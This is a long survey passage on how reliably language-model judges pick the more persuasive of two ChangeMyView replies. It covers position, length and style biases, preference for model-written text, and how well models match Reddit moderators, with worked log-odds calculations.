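When a model compares two replies, their order in the prompt often affects which one it picks. This is called position bias. Because of it, Labruna and colleagues stopped showing models both ChangeMyView replies at once.

A model can also change its verdict at random when it gets exactly the same prompt twice, and order can't be the cause of that change. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures three things separately: whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether it picks the same text after the two texts swap places, and whether its changed verdicts lean towards one position.

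### Swapping the order

The standard test is to show a model each pair twice, once in each order, and count the verdicts that change. Suppose a model picks B when it reads A's reply to the library post first, but picks A when it reads B's first. It has chosen the second reply both times, so its verdict depends on the order. Random changes should favor each position about equally often, while position bias makes most of them favor the same one.

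Repeating the same prompt cannot replace swapping the order of the two texts, because a judge that always picked the first text would give the same answer every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it had the strongest position bias of the 21.

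### The second reply wins on ChangeMyView pairs

Labruna and colleagues gave four models two replies without the original post and asked which had more potential to change someone's opinion. They left out o3 because of the cost. The table shows how often each model picked the reply that had earned the delta.

| Model | Winner shown first | Winner shown second | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
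| Gemma-3-12B | 31.4% | 85.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37.6% | 78.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.4% | 84.0% | 60.4% |

The researchers used settings that make a model give the same answer every time, so random variation can't explain the difference. The gap between the first two columns is the minimum share of pairs in which the model changed its choice. It is 51% for Llama and between 41% and 54% for the others.

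*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) reports a similar test on the 807 test pairs, using versions of the same four models and Microsoft's Phi-4. All five favoured the second reply, but the size of the effect varied. Llama's gap was 35 points, compared with 51 in the other study, perhaps because the two studies worded their prompts differently or used different versions of the model.

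All these models are small or have since been replaced, so the figures may not describe the judges that people use in late 2026.

### Separating position from the argument

A simple model can estimate how well Llama would have done without the bias. It uses the logit of a probability, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50% and negative when *p* is lower:

logit P(first chosen) = *d* + *b*

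Here *d* is the advantage of the first reply and *b* is the effect of position. If the reply with the delta has an advantage *a*, then *d* is *a* when that reply comes first and −*a* when it comes second.

1. With the winner first, Llama picked the first reply 30.70% of the time, so *a* + *b* = logit(0.3070) = −0.81.
2. With the winner second, it picked the winner 81.67% of the time and the first reply 18.33% of the time, so −*a* + *b* = logit(0.1833) = −1.49.
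3. Adding the two equations gives *b* ≈ −1.15, and subtracting them gives *a* ≈ 0.34.
4. Without the bias, *b* would be 0, and Llama would pick the winner with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.34) ≈ 0.58.

Position affects this Llama model's choice more than three times as strongly as which reply won the delta. If two replies were equally good, the model would pick the second about 76% of the time. But removing the bias would raise its accuracy only from about 56% to 58%. By the same calculation, accuracy without the bias would be 59% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 62% for Gemma and 63% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is 2 to 4 points above each model's average over the two orders. Position bias is therefore not the main reason these models so often failed to pick the reply that won the delta.

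The calculation wrongly treats all pairs as alike. Llama may have strongly preferred one reply in some pairs, sometimes the losing one, and had almost no preference in others. Position would then decide the choice only in pairs where Llama's preference was weaker than the effect of position.

### Close pairs change most

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino also gave their models factual questions in Italian, each with one right and one wrong answer. When the prompt included a passage containing the right answer, Gemma was correct 91.8% of the time with that answer first and 90.7% with it second. Order mattered much more on ChangeMyView pairs, where the corresponding figures were 30.2% and 82.3%.

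Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six models on 200 argumentative essays by school students, which people had already graded. When the two essays in a pair were swapped, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict in 84% of the pairs whose grades were furthest apart, but in only 62% of the pairs whose grades were closest. Lech Mazur (2026) tested models on more closely matched pairs, each made up of two lightly edited versions of the same story. GPT-5.4 changed its choice after a swap in 66% of the pairs on which it gave a decisive verdict, and the median model did so in 45%.

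Brocai and Becker argue that changed verdicts on close pairs do little harm, because putting two almost equally good essays in the wrong order barely affects a ranking, and each essay is also compared with many others. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 34% of the essay pairs, but its ranking matched the human grades about as well as GPT-5.4 mini's did (correlations of 0.668 and 0.674).

This defence doesn't help much with a single ChangeMyView pair, because there are no other comparisons to average over. The pairs also seem to be hard to judge, since Hidey and McKeown's online workers did little better than guessing. The judge's choice matters only if one reply is better than the other, and the delta suggests that the poster, whose opinion counts most here, often found one better.

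### Newer models

Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that went to the first position, across both orders of each pair. On pairs of chatbot answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038 and GPT-5.4 0.083. Twelve of the 21 judges scored below 0.05, and the highest score was Qwen's 0.192. By the same measure, the four models in the ChangeMyView table score between 0.20 and 0.27. The newer models look much less biased, though some of the difference probably comes from the task. Norman and colleagues also switched off their judges' built-in reasoning, so the results may not apply to normal use.

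Most judges were more affected by the order of the answers when the questions were harder. Among 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 9% on the chatbot answers to 17% on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on the chatbot answers. They were also the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, so they may have easily decided pairs that other models found close.

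A model's low score on one task is a poor guide to its behavior on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a low 0.041 in the study by Norman and colleagues. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of text summaries on which the same model's verdict changed with the order of the summaries. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first in only one.

The same model can favour the first position in one test and the second in another. GPT-4o mini mostly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but it favoured the first response in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). In Brocai and Becker's tests, nearly all of GPT-5.4 mini's changed verdicts favoured the second text when it judged student essays, and the first when it judged which of two passages was easier to read.

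Gemma-3-12B favoured the second reply when it judged ChangeMyView pairs. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that stronger arguments tend to follow weaker ones. But the same model favoured the first of two argumentative essays, so nobody can safely assume the direction of the bias without testing each judge on each task.

Position can also have large effects on individual questions even when its average effect is small. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1 mini mostly preferred the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is close enough to half that it could be chance. But position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29. The model favored the first response on some questions and the second on others, so the effects largely cancelled out in the average.

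### The last speaker in a debate

Early tests suggested that models favour whoever speaks last. *Debatrix* (2024) had GPT-4 judge debates among four teams, two on each side. GPT-4 always picked one of the two teams in the closing half, usually the one that spoke last. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured the side that concluded the debate. GPT-3.5's verdicts also depended on the labels for the two sides, such as "A" and "B". A preference for a label can look like a preference for a position if each position always has the same label, as in the ChangeMyView test, where the second reply was always "Message 2".

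More recent results differ on which position judges favour. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the judge favoured the second debater when the debaters took turns, whichever models were debating. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges favoured the first argument. In one condition, these judges were right 77–82% of the time before reading a debate. Afterwards, they were right 87–95% of the time if the argument for the correct answer came first, but only 29–59% if it came second.

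A preference for the last speaker isn't necessarily a bias. *Debatrix* suggests that the last speaker may seem more convincing because they can rebut everyone else without being rebutted. Swapping the speeches wouldn't show whether the judge is biased, since a rebuttal makes little sense before the speech it answers. A fairer test would have both sides write without seeing each other's arguments, and then swap the order.

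In a ChangeMyView pair, both challengers are answering the poster and not each other, so the advantage of having the last word can't easily explain why models preferred the second reply. Posters slightly favoured early replies, so showing the models the replies in forum order would put the more likely winner first, where the models were less likely to choose it.

Position bias can also look like independent judgment. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* measures how often a model deciding a legal case sides with the more skilled of two advocates. A model that decided by position would score as hard to persuade, because the advocates' skill would not affect its verdicts.

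### Remedies and their costs

The main remedies differ in how many requests to the model they need.

| Remedy | Requests for one pair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | Many verdicts still depend on the order |
| Both orders | 2 | No clear choice when the verdict changes |
| Independent scoring | 2 | Ties, and no direct comparison |
| Fitted position term | 32 in the ChangeMyView test by Arnaudo and colleagues | Needs many comparisons |

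Randomizing the order of the replies is enough to measure a judge's average accuracy, because winning and losing replies then come second equally often and neither group benefits from the bias. It doesn't make any particular verdict more reliable. For at least half of the pairs, Llama's choice would still change if the order were reversed, so a person using it to choose a reply to post would often get whichever one the random draw had put in the better position.

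Judging each pair in both orders shows which verdicts to trust. If Llama never chose the first-listed reply in both orders, the figures in the table mean that it chose the winner both times in 30.7% of pairs, chose the loser both times in 18.3%, and changed its choice in the other 51%. When it chose the same reply both times, it was right 63% of the time (30.7 / 49). On the same assumption, the other three models were right 63–69% of the time when they chose the same reply in both orders.

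If the user settles the other half of the pairs by coin toss, Llama's overall accuracy returns to 56%, the same as with random order. The extra request therefore doesn't improve overall accuracy, and a stable verdict can still be wrong, but it shows the user when the judge has no stable preference.

Independent scoring avoids the problem because the model never sees the two replies together, but it didn't clearly make the models in the ChangeMyView test more accurate. They were right 54–57% of the time when they scored each reply without the post, compared with 56–60% when they compared the replies directly in random order. Three of the four models did slightly better with direct comparison, which the researchers abandoned, although the differences are small enough to be chance. Order can still affect independent scores, because a scoring guide has to list its options in some order and models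 can favour options at particular places in the list.

Labruna and colleagues also had models write four paraphrases of each reply, then compared the paraphrases in random order using five different prompts. This took many more requests, and accuracy was only 51–54%.

**A fitted position term** estimates the bias and subtracts it. Arnaudo and colleagues add a position term to the Bradley–Terry model, the method that Ocampo and colleagues used to rank arguments:

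P(first chosen) = σ(score of first − score of second + *β*)

Here each score is the logarithm of a text's strength, σ converts a logit into a probability, and *β* is the effect of position. Because every text has its own score, the method doesn't assume that all pairs are alike, but it works only if each text appears in several comparisons. The researchers also randomised the order so that a small error in *β* would have little effect on the scores.

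They fitted such a model to the verdicts of four recent judges on two sets of 100 student essays, with every essay appearing in 40 comparisons. *β* differed in sign and size between judges, and its largest absolute value was 2.6. A judge with that bias would choose the essay in the favoured position 93% of the time if the two essays were equally good. Even so, the corrected scores ranked the essays much as people had, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92.

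The correction was less useful on ChangeMyView. Arnaudo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare each test reply with 16 training replies on the 29 discovered features, and fitted a position term for each feature. A statistical model picked the winner in 61.4% of pairs using the resulting scores, compared with 62.6% using scores from GPT-5.4 mini rating each reply by itself. The extra comparisons also produced no gain for the two other feature sets they scored both ways.

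A fitted term also assumes that position has the same effect on every pair. If a judge favours the first text on some questions and the second on others, as GPT-4.1 mini did, the fitted *β* could be close to zero even though position decided many of the verdicts. Identifying those verdicts requires judging each pair in both orders.

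## Preference for length and style

When only one of two ChangeMyView replies earned a delta, it was the longer one about 60% of the time. A language-model judge's preference for long replies may therefore be a mistake, or it may accurately reflect what persuades people. Whether the preference is a bias depends on the standard used, such as what original posters find convincing or how sound the reasoning is.

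Suppose commenter B's reply about e-book licences is 60 words long. B could double its length by adding what a library pays for a popular novel in each format, or by making the same point twice. A judge that prefers the version with prices to the original has probably chosen both the better argument and the one more likely to earn a delta. Preferring the repetitive version is a mistake about the reasoning, which hasn't improved, but it could still match the delta if repetition impresses posters too.

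*MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of AI systems that hold spoken conversations, compares model judges with human judges. On its measure of preference for longer responses, the models scored +17.3% and people scored +12.9%. If human preference is the standard, only the 4.4-point difference is bias.

Some researchers use "length bias" to mean lower accuracy on long arguments, which a judge can show without preferring them. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked short debate arguments more accurately than long ones, and worked examples or step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap.

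### Which features sway posters and models

Chen and colleagues measured what posters and models responded to in the same replies. They fitted one logistic regression to the posters' decisions and another to the answers of all eight models playing the poster. This method estimates how each feature changes the odds of a "yes" while the other features stay the same:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

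Here *p* is the probability of a "yes", each *x* is a feature, and *e*^*b* is that feature's odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with more "yes" answers, and one below 1 with fewer.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio for posters | Odds ratio for models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
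| Assertive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Formatting such as bullet points | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We", "our" and similar words | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Suppose a reply of average length has a 50% chance of a delta, which means odds of 1. A reply one standard deviation longer would have odds of 1.46, and so a chance of 1.46 / 2.46, or 59%. For the models, the same increase in length would raise the chance of a "yes" from 50% to 58%. (This assumes that the researchers put these features on a standard scale, as they did in a larger analysis of 40 features.)

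**The models favoured long replies slightly less than posters did when awarding deltas.** They favoured them even less when answering as observers. The figures combine eight models, so one of them could still strongly prefer long replies.

Posters and models differ most clearly on new vocabulary, though the effect is modest. From a starting point of 50%, one standard deviation more new vocabulary would raise a reply's chance to 53% with posters and lower it to 48% with models. A reply to the library post that returned to shelves and budgets would share more words with the post than B's reply about publishers and licences. A model might treat that overlap as relevance, while the poster has already thought about shelves and budgets.

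Assertive words had a statistically significant effect on posters and not on models, but that doesn't mean the two effects differ significantly. A rough calculation from the sample sizes puts the gap between 1.07 and 1.01 at a little under two standard errors, so it could be chance.

Formatting shows the same problem more clearly. Its odds ratios for models and posters are almost identical, so they give no reason to think that formatting sways models more than posters. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the number of features, the adjusted p-value was 0.019 for models and 0.050 for posters, which just missed the threshold. The regression for models could detect smaller effects because it used about 48,000 judgments, while the one for posters used about 6,000 decisions. The paper describes the result inconsistently. Its abstract lists formatting among the things that models favour, its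 introduction reports that models showed no sensitivity to it, and its results section calls it a borderline case.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that longer posts are harder to overturn for both people and models, but their sample can't show this for people. Each pair contains one winning and one losing reply, so exactly half the sampled replies to any post earned deltas, whatever the post's length. The small effect of post length in the posters' regression (0.95) must come from the adjustment for other features, perhaps because long posts attract long replies. The larger effect for models (0.83) could be real, because a model can answer yes more often to some posts than to others.

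### Emotion and credibility

The same study used GPT-5.1 to label replies by the three classical means of persuasion. Logos is an appeal to reason or evidence, pathos an appeal to emotion, and ethos an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or an expert source. A reply could have more than one label. On a sample of 100 replies, GPT-5.1 agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

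| Appeals in the reply | Share of replies | Persuaded posters | Persuaded models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 1.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | 0.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Reason, emotion and credibility | 15.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Models seem to undervalue purely emotional replies, but the evidence is limited. The percentages imply that there were only 60 such replies, 25 of which earned deltas, so the posters' figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 17-point gap is probably not due entirely to chance, but it would matter little for most choices between replies, since only one reply in a hundred relied on emotion alone.

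Chen and colleagues also conclude that models give credibility too much weight, because models were more likely than posters to accept replies that combined it with other appeals. Part of that difference is simpler to explain, because the published rates imply that models accepted somewhat more than half of all replies, while posters gave deltas to exactly half. Models would therefore tend to accept more replies of most kinds. Replies that use all three appeals are probably also longer than average. Posters and models accepted almost the same share of replies that appealed only to credibility, but there were apparently only 13 of these.

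A judge may well also give too much weight to citations, especially if it can't open the links. *BiasScope* (2026) defines authority bias as relying too much on cited sources, or on phrases such as "studies show", while disregarding whether the content is logical and accurate. But on ChangeMyView, links helped a reply with posters at least as much as with models, so a judge that rewards links agrees with posters in that respect. It might still favor bad reasoning if the linked page doesn't support the claim.

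### Confident and cautious wording

LLM judges may also penalise a writer for admitting doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form, but only 47.8% with expressions of doubt added. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct.

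These were factual questions and the models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ for arguments or current judges. A similar penalty would be a serious problem on ChangeMyView, where the reply that qualified its claims more carefully won in about 60% of the pairs that Arnaudo and colleagues tested. But in Chen and colleagues' larger analysis, the number of hedging words had no clear effect on posters or models.

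Careful qualification and assertive wording could both help persuade posters, since a reply can limit its claim and still state it firmly. For example, "Publishers of most bestsellers certainly charge libraries again" is more careful than "all publishers charge again" and more confident than "I'm not sure, but publishers may charge again".

### Text written by language models

All the replies in the Winning Arguments corpus date from before language models could write them, so a judge's accuracy on those pairs doesn't measure whether it favours model-written text. Such a bias would matter if someone used the judge to choose between a person's reply and a model's draft.

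Outside argument, language models show a large preference for model-written text. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gave models a choice between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the published data, which cover five models used both as writers and as judges. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

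A judge might favour text from its own model in particular, or model-written text in general. Żatuchin separated the two by treating each result as a sum of three parts: how attractive the writer's text was to all the judges, how much the judge favoured model-written text overall, and any extra preference when the judge and the writer were the same model. This extra preference averaged 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The study would probably have detected a true effect of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the calculations use public data.

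Other studies find that some models favour their own text. Żatuchin's review includes *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own text and nine favoured other text of equal quality. If the main problem is a taste that models share, neither switching to another company's model nor taking a vote among several models will solve it.

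People may share this preference when they judge arguments. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had GPT-3.5 write replies to ChangeMyView posts. They showed online workers 100 posts, each with GPT-3.5's reply and a human comment that had helped to earn a delta. Three workers judged each pair, and in 83% of cases the majority thought GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's view.

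This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 would have earned more deltas. The workers were onlookers, and Hidey and McKeown's workers had done little better than guessing at predicting what persuaded a poster. The comparison may also have been unfair to some human comments. When a challenger earned a delta after several messages, the researchers counted all of that person's earlier comments in the thread as opinion-changing, so some may have made little sense out of context. Differences in length could also have affected the choices.

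A judge that preferred GPT-3.5's replies would therefore agree with most onlookers, but nobody knows whether it would agree with the posters. There is reason to doubt it, because the model-written replies lacked some features associated with success. Dönmez and Falenska used trained classifiers to detect nine social purposes in each text, such as conveying knowledge or expressing trust. The odds that a comment conveyed knowledge were 84% higher among comments that earned deltas than among those that didn't. For model-written replies, the odds were 47% lower than for the comments that earned deltas. Nearly all the model-written replies expressed trust in the poster, often with an opening such as "I understand your perspective", but this was one of the rarest purposes in successful human comments.

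In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) also compared human replies on the forum with replies from three models. The models used a less varied vocabulary and a more positive tone than people did. Their replies were closer to textbook standards of a good argument, which call for it to be well justified, cogent and explicitly respectful. They also matched the style of the original post more closely.

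That last difference could matter a great deal, because Chen and colleagues found that models favour replies whose vocabulary is close to the post's, while posters favour new vocabulary. If model-written replies also share more of the post's words, a model judge would prefer them for a quality that makes them less persuasive to posters. This is only a plausible guess, since a reply can match a post's style without repeating its words. A direct test would have judges choose between model-written and human replies, and would record which replies changed the poster's mind.

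### Controlling for length and style

The most direct way to control for length is to compare texts of equal length, which Tan and colleagues did by cutting the longer opening reply in each pair to match the shorter one. Overlap with the original post remained a good predictor of which reply won, but their model based on style became much less accurate. Before the cut, winning replies contained more hedges, more phrases such as "for example" and more positive words than losing replies. After the cut, the differences in hedges and example phrases were not significant, and winning replies contained fewer positive words.

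Cutting a reply can remove the argument that earned the delta. Suppose A's reply to the library post has 80 words and B's has 120. If B earned the delta with the point about licences in the last 40 words, cutting B's reply to 80 words removes that point. For this reason, Tan and colleagues warn that a feature may be useful even if it stops predicting the winner in the shortened texts.

A gentler method keeps the texts whole and estimates the effect of style statistically. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

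P(*i* beats *j*) = σ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ + **w** · **x**)

Here *θ* is the strength of each competitor, **x** lists the differences in style between the two texts, and **w** measures how much each difference sways the judge. The style features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. σ converts a logit into a probability, as in the model for position bias.

For example, suppose two replies are equally strong but one is 100 words longer, and a judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. The effect of the 100 extra words is then ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41 in logits. If the judge has a 70% chance of preferring another reply that is 100 words longer than the alternative, the logit of that chance is 0.85. Subtracting 0.41 to remove the effect of length leaves 0.44, which is a 61% chance.

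This adjustment can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If replies with 100 more words usually contain a better example, the fitted effect of length includes some of the example's value, and subtracting that effect penalises good replies. The adjustment could also make a judge worse at predicting deltas, since posters favour long replies too. A judge used to predict deltas should match the posters' preference for length.

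Two other controls change the judge's input. Arnaudo and colleagues told their judges of student essays not to count "length in itself" as a difference in quality, but the judges may not have complied. Researchers can also have a model rewrite both texts in the same style. According to Żatuchin's review, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that this reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. But rewriting an argument could also change how persuasive it is, since clarity and tone are part of what persuades people.

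### Why a ranking can be right when single choices are wrong

Remeli and Hardt provide the best evidence that style matters less than critics fear. They used five tests with known answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science, and had between 10 and 27 language models answer each test in their own words. A judge then compared two answers to the same question, without being shown the correct answer, and chose the one it judged more likely to be right. They ranked the models from these choices. When the judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, the ranking had a correlation above 0.9 with the models' accuracy on four of the five tests.

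Correcting for style and for any preference for models from the judge's own family barely changed the rankings. This is surprising because in about 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some other basis, such as appearance.

Repetition could be a useful cue. Some models kept repeating themselves after giving their final answer, and these answers were more likely to be wrong. To test whether repetition itself affected the judge, the researchers added it to the first answer in pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong. OpenAI's o3 then chose that answer 29% of the time, down from 65%. When exactly one answer was right, adding repetition made no clear difference. A judge that chose against repetition therefore tended to favour the more accurate model, even when the two answers were equally correct.

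Averaging explains much of the rest. Suppose a judge compares two writers on many questions and picks the better writer's text 55% of the time. If its errors are independent, the probability that most of its choices favour the better writer is 84% after 101 questions, 98% after 401, and 99.9% after 1,001. Remeli and Hardt collected between about 5,000 and 115,000 comparisons for each test, so a judge that was often wrong could still rank the models well.

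Averaging removes a style preference only if neither writer consistently benefits from it. Suppose the judge picks the better writer's text 55% of the time when the lengths are equal, and the longer of two equally good texts 57% of the time. In log-odds, the advantage from quality is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, and the advantage from length is ln(0.57 / 0.43), or 0.28. If the worse writer always writes longer texts, the judge picks the better writer's text only 48% of the time. With more comparisons, the majority becomes more likely to favour the worse writer.

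In Remeli and Hardt's tests, the differences in accuracy were apparently large enough, or the differences in style small enough, that this rarely happened. They had removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, although they report that this had little effect on the results. They note that their findings cover only questions with known answers. An argument about library budgets has no known answer, so style may have more influence on the choice.

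The results for arguments are weaker. Ocampo and colleagues ranked arguments from about 22 comparisons each, and their best judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at only 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure. Comparing the same argument many times doesn't average out the effect of its style, because a long argument is long in every comparison. But style may not be the main reason for the low correlations, since the human ranking was based on single workers' choices. The judges that Arnaudo and colleagues tested on student essays did much better, so the method can work when judges and people reward similar qualities.

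A language model choosing between two replies to one ChangeMyView post could repeat the comparison a thousand times and average its answers. This would reduce random variation, but a preference for familiar vocabulary would still favour the same reply every time.

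## How far models agree with forum moderators

Posters award deltas for arguments that change their minds. Moderators judge whether a comment follows the forum's rules and contributes to the discussion, so they may leave up a reply that persuades nobody or remove one that would have earned a delta. Researchers have also tested language models against moderators' decisions, but a model can do well on these tests without being able to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

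### What ChangeMyView's moderators enforce

*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) lists the forum's five rules for comments as they stood in 2021–22, with examples of comments that moderators removed.

| Rule | What it requires | Example of a removed comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contest the view | A direct reply to the post must challenge some part of the view or ask a clarifying question | A reply from someone who simply agreed with the poster |
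| 2. No hostility | Users may not be rude, even if someone else started it | "You're kind of a tool." |
| 3. No accusations of bad faith | Users may not accuse anyone of being unwilling to change their view | "You're clearly not interested in hearing the other side." |
| 4. Proper use of deltas | Users must award a delta if they acknowledge a change of view, explain the change, and use deltas for nothing else | A delta given because the other user at least understood the writer's feelings |
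| 5. Meaningful contribution | A comment must be more than a link, a joke or a "written upvote" | "Big word brain hurt. Me smash." |

None of these rules covers whether an argument is sound or convincing. Rule 4 comes closest, but it is about reporting a change of view honestly. It bans deltas given sarcastically, as a joke or just to show approval.

DeltaBot registers and counts deltas, and its role seems mostly clerical. Moderators enforce rule 4, and they tend to warn the user rather than remove the comment immediately. Some improper deltas may therefore stay on the forum, where a researcher could mistake them for real changes of view.

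Moderators removed 22,788 comments by hand between January 2015 and March 2018, or about 580 a month, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019). Each removal counts as a public formal warning, which the commenter can appeal. Moderators typically ban users only after three removals.

### How consistent moderators are

Moderators don't always agree with one another, which limits how well any model can match them. Koshy and colleagues had four of ChangeMyView's 19 moderators review 134 old comments. Two moderators judged each comment, and they disagreed 14% of the time. Their verdicts differed from the original decisions 26% of the time. The sample was small. It also deliberately included awkward cases, such as comments that users had reported but moderators had left up, so disagreement is probably rarer on ordinary comments.

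The forum's users are worse than models at predicting what moderators will do. In a survey of 798 users, participants expected moderators to remove 39% of the comments reported under rule 1, but moderators had removed 80%. The correlation between users' own preferences and the moderators' decisions ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the rule.

After reading the rules, users marked many more comments as violations, but their choices didn't match the moderators' significantly better. Koshy and colleagues suggest that the written rules may not have a single clear interpretation. A language model is in much the same position as these users if its prompt contains the rules but no record of how moderators apply them.

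### Tests across Reddit

In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the description and rules of each of 95 Reddit communities and asked whether it would remove particular comments. For each community, they sampled 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. The model's accuracy in the median community was 64%. Its precision, the share of its removals that moderators had also removed, was 83%. Its recall, the share of the moderators' removals that it found, was 40%.

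Accuracy ranged from 81.5% on a forum about films to 38.5% on r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions. The r/askscience figure is hard to reconcile with the precision of 87% and recall of 11% that the paper reports for the same forum, which on a balanced sample would mean an accuracy of about 55%. Whichever accuracy is correct, the model missed nearly all the comments that r/askscience's moderators had removed.

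A model's strictness can also change when its developer updates it. GPT-3.5's median recall fell from 63% to 40% between its March and June 2023 versions. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) found a similar drop in GPT-4o, from 56% to 45%, between May and August 2024.

Newer models have not clearly done better. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash, on 24,000 cases from 24 mostly political or controversial communities. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Half the cases had ended in removal and half in approval, so random answers would score about 0.5.

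The models scored between 0.58 and 0.61 on cases that only human moderators had handled, without disagreement. When human moderators had overruled one another, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.52, no better than guessing. About one moderation action in seven belonged to a disputed case, but in most of these a person was correcting an automatic filter. For example, one filter had removed a harmless comment about body fat because it contained the word "europoor".

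Alipour and colleagues argue that more capable models may not solve the problem, because the text of a disputed comment often doesn't contain enough information to make the right decision. Their test only partly supports this, because the models received the comment and the community's description and rules, but not the surrounding conversation, which a moderator can read. A remark that looks like trolling by itself may be an obvious joke in context.

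### Results on ChangeMyView

ChangeMyView seems to be one of the easier forums for models to moderate. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compared prompted models with small models they had trained on each forum's past decisions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for four of their seven forums.

| Forum | GPT-4o mini, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted | Mistral, trained on the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
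| r/changemyview | 79.4 | 74.9 | 91.8 |
| r/politics | 71.8 | 72.2 | 78.1 |
| r/science | 42.9 | 66.6 | 72.7 |
| r/AskHistorians | 26.3 | 38.2 | 76.9 |

Training models on moderators' past decisions helped on all four forums, much as labelled pairs helped simple statistical models predict deltas. Putting a few examples in the prompt did not work as well as training. When Zhan and colleagues showed GPT-4o two or four randomly chosen decisions from ChangeMyView, its accuracy was about 76%, compared with an average of 91% for their trained models.

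The four moderators matched earlier decisions 74% of the time, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o is as reliable as a moderator, because the samples differed. The moderators' sample was full of comments that someone had reported. Zhan and colleagues drew half of theirs from all the comments that moderators had left up, most of which were probably easy to approve.

The balanced samples also make models look more useful than they would be on a live forum, where moderators remove only a small share of comments. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of comments in popular Reddit communities are antisocial. On their balanced ChangeMyView test, the trained models had an average precision of 90% and recall of 93%, which implies that they wrongly flagged about 10% of acceptable comments. If both error rates stayed the same, precision would fall quickly as violations became rarer:

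| Share of comments that moderators remove | Share of the model's removals that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

If moderators removed 5% of comments, about two-thirds of the comments the model flagged would be acceptable. Its overall accuracy would be 90%, below the 95% that a program could get by never removing anything.

Some of the models' apparent errors are probably oversights by the moderators. The trained models flagged comments, such as a bare "Δ", that moderators had left up. The moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data, and Zhan and colleagues judged that the models were right in these cases.

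They counted another case as a genuine mistake by the trained model, which flagged a three-word reply ("Very succinctly stated") to a comment of more than 300 words. The larger models didn't flag it. But the reply looks a lot like the "written upvotes" that rule 5 forbids, so the moderators may have missed it. A comment can stay on the forum without a moderator having reviewed it. Deltas have a similar limitation, because a reply can persuade someone without receiving one.

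### Which rules are harder for models

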